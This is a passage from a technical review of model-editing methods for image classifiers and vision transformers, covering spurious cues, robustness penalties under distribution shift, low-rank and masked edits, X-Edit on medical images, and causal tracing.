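In the 2024 study of six models, removing the selected components from CLIP raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both mismatched groups but lowered it from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% on landbirds on land. If the four groups occurred in the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set, overall accuracy would fall from about 92% to 84%. With equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, the edit would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the birds were on mismatched backgrounds.

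Such a loss of accuracy can be avoided. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads from ViT-L, accuracy on the matching groups changed by at most one percentage point. If the test groups had the same proportions as the training set, overall accuracy would rise from 92.3% to 93.2%. Perhaps their choice of heads removed less information about the birds themselves. But a test with only two classes can't show what else the model lost. The same heads might help it recognize a harbour or distinguish two similar animals from different continents.

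Whether a cue is misleading also depends on what the class means. Yang and colleagues give the example of taxis, which a model may recognize less often when they aren't yellow. Yellow is good evidence of a taxi in some cities, though it isn't part of the definition. Their search would flag both yellow taxis and babies with pacifiers, and they leave it to an expert in the field to decide which of these rules to change.

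That person must also examine each model separately. Classifiers trained on CelebA often do badly on blond men, and the model that Shah and colleagues edited had a worst-group accuracy of 47%. Yang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in CLIP and didn't find it, so editing CLIP to correct it would have been unnecessary.

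## Whether edits hold under changed conditions, and which ingredient makes them work

A classifier edited to treat snow as road will eventually have to label a blurred photograph of a fire truck on snow, or a noisy one taken at dusk, but few of the tests described so far used such images. In the snow study, the researchers limited unintended changes by checking accuracy on ImageNet's standard test photographs, which closely resemble the training photographs.

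Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tested edited models under distribution shift. They edited a VGG16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. Their test images included ImageNet-C, ordinary photographs that a program has corrupted with, for example, blur or artificial weather, and ImageNet-R, paintings and drawings of things from ImageNet's classes. They also list ImageNet-A, photographs that a fixed group of ResNet-50s misclassified, but plot results only for the first two.

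### Two penalties

A shift can expose damage to the model's old task, or it can undo the edit. Brown and colleagues measure each with a difference in accuracy:

original-task penalty = edited model on shifted ImageNet images − unedited model on the same images

editing-task penalty = edited model on shifted test images for the edit − edited model on the same images without the shift

When the snow edit is tested with blur, the original-task penalty uses blurred pictures from all of ImageNet's classes, many of which are dogs. The editing-task penalty uses blurred pictures of vehicles on snow. Negative numbers are losses, and every editing method in the study had losses on both measures.

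The editing-task losses are weaker evidence of fragility than they seem, because the penalty compares the edited model only with itself, and blur makes almost any classifier less accurate. Suppose an edit raises accuracy on snowy vehicles from 50% to 80%, and accuracy on blurred snowy vehicles from 30% to 55%. The penalty is −25 points, even though 25 points of the edit's 30-point gain remain under blur. An edit that did nothing would get a better penalty of −20. Measuring fragility would require subtracting the unedited model's loss from the edited model's.

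The original-task penalty has a proper baseline, but it mixes lost robustness with lost accuracy. If an edit lowers accuracy by two points on both clear and blurred photographs, the penalty is −2 even though blur reduces accuracy by the same amount before and after the edit.

### Which methods lost most

The main experiment reused the repainting pipeline from the classifier study. Combining 17 concepts with 8 styles gave 136 editing tasks. The researchers corrupted each task's test images with 19 effects at 5 strengths.

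Most of the methods the researchers compared train a layer to produce similar features for a photograph and its repainted version. Rewriting changes the layer along the derived direction. Local fine-tuning changes all the layer's weights, and a broader version also trains every earlier layer. The researchers also tested ordinary training on labels, either from a chosen layer onwards or throughout the network. They plotted the penalties instead of tabulating them, and described the order of the methods in words.

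On the editing task, rewriting had a smaller penalty than feature matching in all layers up to the chosen one, which had a smaller penalty than training on labels from a chosen layer onwards. This order held for both VGG16 and the vision transformer. Training the whole network on labels showed no common trend. On the original task, rewriting in VGG16 kept more accuracy than local feature matching on corrupted ImageNet images at all five corruption strengths.

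The choice of layer also mattered, because edits to different layers could have similar accuracy on the editing task but different robustness. The comparison on corrupted ImageNet images averages over the layers, so it doesn't show which layer was safest for a particular edit.

Penalties favour edits that barely change the model, because such edits do little harm to its performance on the old task. They are therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracy the edit gained. The training and test data also overlapped slightly, because the researchers made their exemplars from the same ImageNet photographs whose corrupted copies appear in ImageNet-C. The overlap was 0.215% of those photographs on average and 1.04% at most, so it probably had little effect. Any effect should have made the edited models look better.

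### One-layer interpolation

Brown and colleagues asked whether PAINT's mixing of old and new weights would still work if training changed only one layer. In their one-layer interpolation, the edited layer has the weights

(1 − α)W + αW′

where W′ comes from local fine-tuning, and the rest of the network keeps its original weights.

They first tried mixing on VGG16 and the snowy vehicles. As α rose, accuracy on the vehicles generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet fell, but the curve between the two bulged outwards. An intermediate mixture therefore kept more ImageNet accuracy than a proportional trade would allow. A rank-one edit gave curves of the same general shape. For such an edit, W′ = W + UVᵀ, so the mixture is

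W + αUVᵀ

and α simply sets the strength of the edit, like the sliders for combining warped image generators.

If only the final layer changes, the class scores change linearly as α goes from 0 to 1. The usual classification loss is a convex function of those scores, meaning that its graph along any straight line curves upwards. So if training has reached the minimum loss at α = 1, the training loss must fall steadily as α rises to 1. This guarantee doesn't apply to accuracy, or to edits of earlier layers, where nonlinear steps follow the edit.

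The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP to recognize handwritten digits and house numbers, and to estimate distance in driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. For digits and house numbers, interpolating the whole model gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the new task and on ImageNet than changing any single layer. For KITTI, changing one of the later layers gave higher accuracy on the new task at a given ImageNet accuracy. Later layers did worse than earlier ones on house numbers, so no single layer suited every task.

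One-layer interpolation did better on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) than these results suggest. For all three tasks, interpolating some single layer kept more accuracy than interpolating the whole model over at least part of the range of α. This held at every α measured for KITTI, but only near α = 1 for digits and house numbers. Results on drawings and paintings were similar. In all these cases, interpolating some other layers did worse than interpolating the whole model.

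Accuracy on shifted images usually rises and falls with accuracy on ordinary ones. A model has effective robustness when it does better on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Brown and colleagues see signs of this in the one-layer models, because whole-model interpolation beat them on ordinary ImageNet images for two of the tasks but did not always beat them on the corrupted ones.

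Comparing the methods at equal α biases the result towards the single layer. The same α can change behaviour much less when only one layer moves, and a model that has learned less of the new task keeps more of its old robustness. The single layer's advantage on digits and house numbers appeared near α = 1, where few people would want to use the whole-model version anyway, since PAINT gets most of its gain on digits at a much smaller α.

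### Low rank without the memory theory

Rewriting lets the layer's response change along only one or a few input directions, which it computes from the second-moment matrix C and the marked keys. Brown and colleagues' direct low-rank editing keeps the low rank but learns the directions instead of computing them. It starts from random values and trains both factors of the update UVᵀ, as geometric rewriting does. Rewriting trains only U, because V holds the computed directions. In Brown and colleagues' implementation, a rank-one edit to VGG16's last convolution has 512 free parameters if the direction is computed and 1,024 if it is learned, both tiny fractions of the full layer's parameter count.

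They conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the restriction on rank alone. This is plausible because any rank-one change leaves the layer's response to keys orthogonal to its direction unchanged, however that direction was chosen. Training on pairs of clear and snowy roads can also find a direction that separates snow from road, without using C.

Such training can't account for what else lies along that direction. Two directions might separate snow from road equally well in the exemplars, while one of them is also common in clouds and white walls. The exemplars give the optimizer no reason to avoid that one, but C does, because it summarizes keys from many images. A learned direction would therefore probably do about as well on the edit itself but cause more collateral change.

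The published results test this only partly. Direct low-rank editing had a worse editing-task penalty than rewriting in both VGG16 and the vision transformer, so the derivation seems to help when images are corrupted. But collateral change would show up in the original-task penalty, and for that penalty the researchers compared rewriting with local fine-tuning, not with direct low-rank editing.

Their rewriting method also differed from the original because they mistakenly subtracted the average key before computing C. This removes the component that all keys share, so the computed direction no longer tilts away from it, and the edit changes the layer's response to an average key more than it should. The researchers expect little effect because nearby normalization steps keep the averages small. In VGG16, though, each normalization is followed by a step that sets negative numbers to zero,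 so the average of the features entering the next convolution must be above zero. If the mistake mattered, it probably made rewriting look less effective than it is.

The objective also differs from that of the snow edit, where the unedited network's response to the road was a fixed target. In the objective for direct low-rank editing, as Brown and colleagues write it, both the original and the repainted image pass through the edited weights. The layer can then reduce the error either by moving its response to snow towards its response to road or by responding less to whatever distinguishes the two.

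The largest gap concerns generalization to classes not used for the edit. Brown and colleagues trained on images from every class in the test set, while the classifier study took all its exemplars from one class and tested the others. Gains on those other classes were the main reason to prefer rewriting to fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether direct low-rank editing also produces such gains.

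Earlier ablations don't separate the effect of low rank from that of the derived direction, because freeing a layer in a generator or a classifier removed both. The comparison in geometric rewriting comes closer, since it tested learned directions against fixed ones of the same rank, but it covered only changes of shape. There is therefore good evidence that low rank helps, while the evidence for the derived direction is mostly theoretical, with some support from the corruption tests. An experiment that trained learned and derived rank-one edits on spaniels in snow, then tested both on croquet balls, would settle much of the question of whether the derived direction matters.

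How much either ingredient adds also depends on how good the fine-tuning baseline is. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that earlier work on language models used flawed implementations of fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning outperformed the leading editing methods once these were corrected and the weights to train were chosen carefully. The same may not hold for image classifiers, but a weak baseline would make any editing method look better.

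### Learning which weights to change in a vision transformer

The snow edit also required a person to name the faulty concept, mark it in the image and supply the appearance the network should treat as equivalent. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that needs only one misclassified image and its correct label. They fine-tune the network on that image but restrict which weights may change.

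Each layer of a vision transformer has attention heads followed by a feedforward network, which applies two matrices to each vector separately. The researchers first fine-tuned different groups of three consecutive layers on 100 photographs of volleyballs that the model had labelled "basketball". Training the feedforward networks in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting predictions on similar images and preserving predictions on other images. Training the attention weights did more damage to unrelated predictions.

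Within those three layers, a second network chooses the weights. It takes the class token of the misclassified image and outputs a mask, which marks each row or column of the six matrices as trainable or frozen. To train this second network without collecting thousands of real errors, the researchers paste a patch from another picture onto an ordinary photograph, which shifts the model's prediction. They then proceed in two nested loops:

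- The inner loop takes five steps of fine-tuning on the weights that the mask allows, to bring the prediction for the altered picture back to that for the original.
- The outer loop adjusts the mask-making network so that those few steps succeed, with a penalty for marking many weights as trainable.

Training the mask-making network takes about nine hours on one graphics card. For a real error, the network produces a mask, and the edit briefly fine-tunes the model on the image and its label. A threshold controls how many weights may change, from 12.4% of the model down to 0.83% in the reported tests.

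### Measuring generalization and locality

To find errors, the researchers searched Flickr for images on which the model disagreed most with a stronger classifier. They sorted 2,354 of these photographs into 16 groups, such as volleyballs mistaken for basketballs or ambulances mistaken for minibuses. Two more groups contain generated images, one with 860 oil paintings and the other with 1,092 images of objects under stage lighting.

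The generalization rate for a group is measured by editing the model on one image, testing it on all the others, and repeating this for every image. The volleyball group has 123 photographs, which gives 123 × 122 = 15,006 tests. The locality rate is the share of unrelated images on which the edited model keeps its prediction. Yang and colleagues argue that ImageNet's test set is too easy for measuring locality, because most of its images lie far from the boundary between two classes. They selected 2,071 images on which the unedited model was nearly undecided. An edit can change many predictions on these images while hardly affecting average accuracy on ImageNet, so the locality rate on them is a stricter check than the 0.25-point limit in the classifier study.

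A high generalization rate is easier to reach in the natural groups, where all the images in a group have the same correct label. For example, an edit could do well on volleyballs by raising the "volleyball" score whenever a ball appears. The oil paintings cover 22 classes and the stage-lit objects 32, so an edit made on one picture has to help with many different objects. This makes the paintings and stage-lit objects more similar to the test of wooden wheels on cars and scooters.

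Most methods corrected the single image nearly every time, but few combined generalization with locality. The learned masks gave the best balance across the benchmark. Two competing methods bear on the question of ingredients:

- LoRA, which trains low-rank changes to the attention layers, preserved unrelated predictions but generalized poorly.
- An adaptation of ROME, the language-model version of the rank-one update, used earlier data to protect unrelated predictions and also showed little promise on vision transformers.

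Neither result is strong evidence against low rank or the derived direction as such, because the researchers didn't follow their own search results when choosing which weights to edit. They placed the ROME edit in the last feedforward network, although they had found layers 8 to 10 better, and used LoRA to change attention weights, which they had found harmful to edit.

They also replaced the learned masks with random ones that let the same number of weights change. The random masks worked about as well as a penalty that pushes small weight changes to zero, and fell clearly behind the learned masks only when less than 1.65% of the model could change. As in the low-rank finding, limiting the size of the edit provides part of the benefit wherever the edit is allowed, and the choice of location matters more as the limit tightens.

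*Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about where to edit, reporting that attention affects a vision transformer's predictions more than the feedforward networks do. Its method finds the attention heads most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features, then learns a projection matrix that refines the image representation to protect other predictions. The paper reports better generalization and locality than earlier methods. The two findings are compatible because retraining attention weights changes how information moves between all the patches, while removing a head's features only removes information.

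### Protecting directions that other images use

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which corrects vision transformers that classify medical images, also uses a matrix of key products. It takes 500 training images that the model classifies correctly, called anchors, and collects their class tokens' features as they enter the layer to be edited. It puts these features, the keys, in a matrix K₀ and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. The anchors' features lie almost entirely along the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01. A projection P removes those directions, and the edit may change the layer only by ΔW·P. Since PK₀ is almost zero, the layer's response to the anchors' class tokens stays almost exactly the same.

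Rewriting gives less weight to common directions, whereas X-Edit removes them. Suppose the matrix C has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.001, and a key has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. Rewriting multiplies the key by C⁻¹, which gives (0.01, 1, 1000), a vector that points almost entirely along the rarest direction. X-Edit's projection gives (0, 0, 1). The methods differ most when a key lies wholly in common directions. Rewriting can still change the layer's response to that key, although this somewhat disturbs other content, but X-Edit cannot change it.

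The table compares X-Edit with fine-tuning and with the learned masks from 2024. Each cell shows the test accuracy lost, in percentage points, followed by the number of errors corrected.

| Test set | Fine-tuning | Learned masks | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (3,421 images) | 0.94, 14 of 14 | 3.27, 12 of 14 | 0.36, 14 of 14 |
| Skin lesions (2,005) | 4.04, 93 of 93 | 28.38, 77 of 93 | 1.00, 92 of 93 |
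| Retina (400) | 3.50, 38 of 38 | 9.25, 27 of 38 | 0.50, 38 of 38 |
| Liver fibrosis, second task (141) | 56.74, 8 of 8 | 0.00, 1 of 8 | 4.25, 8 of 8 |

X-Edit corrected nearly everything with little loss, although the 4.25 points lost on the liver task amount to six patients' images out of 141. The comparison puts the learned masks at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues developed them for correcting one image at a time.

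These results support using data about other images to decide where an edit may act, as does a further test in which larger sets of anchors reduced the loss of accuracy. But the table counts only corrections of the images used for the edit, so a model that had memorized 93 skin lesions would score as well as one that had learned something about lesions in general.

Liu and colleagues describe the protection as a mathematical guarantee, but it is narrower than that suggests. The edited matrix also processes the image-patch vectors, which K₀ leaves out. An edit can change those vectors in an anchor image, and attention in later layers can carry the change into the class token. The guarantee also covers only the anchors, not images from new patients.

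### Locating a fact and editing it

In language models, ROME (2022) used the rank-one update to replace single facts, such as a landmark's city, and its developers used causal tracing to help choose the layer. Causal tracing adds noise to the words for the subject, restores the original activity at one place in the network, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested on 652 facts whether tracing predicts where an edit works best in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the success of ROME's edits, the tracing result for each fact explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. The last layer probably accounts for much of the layer effect, because average success was above 96% at all the other layers tested. The caution about CLIP's text heads therefore also applies to rank-one edits of generators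 and classifiers, whose success doesn't show where training stored a rule. The result is also a reason to compare X-Edit, which picks three layers per image by causal tracing, with a version that always edits the same three. The choice of layer can still matter in image networks, since the tests on classifiers and vision transformers found clear differences between layers. The result also leaves intact the test that Bau and colleagues used to choose layers in StyleGAN2, because that test didn't trace where any particular rule was stored.
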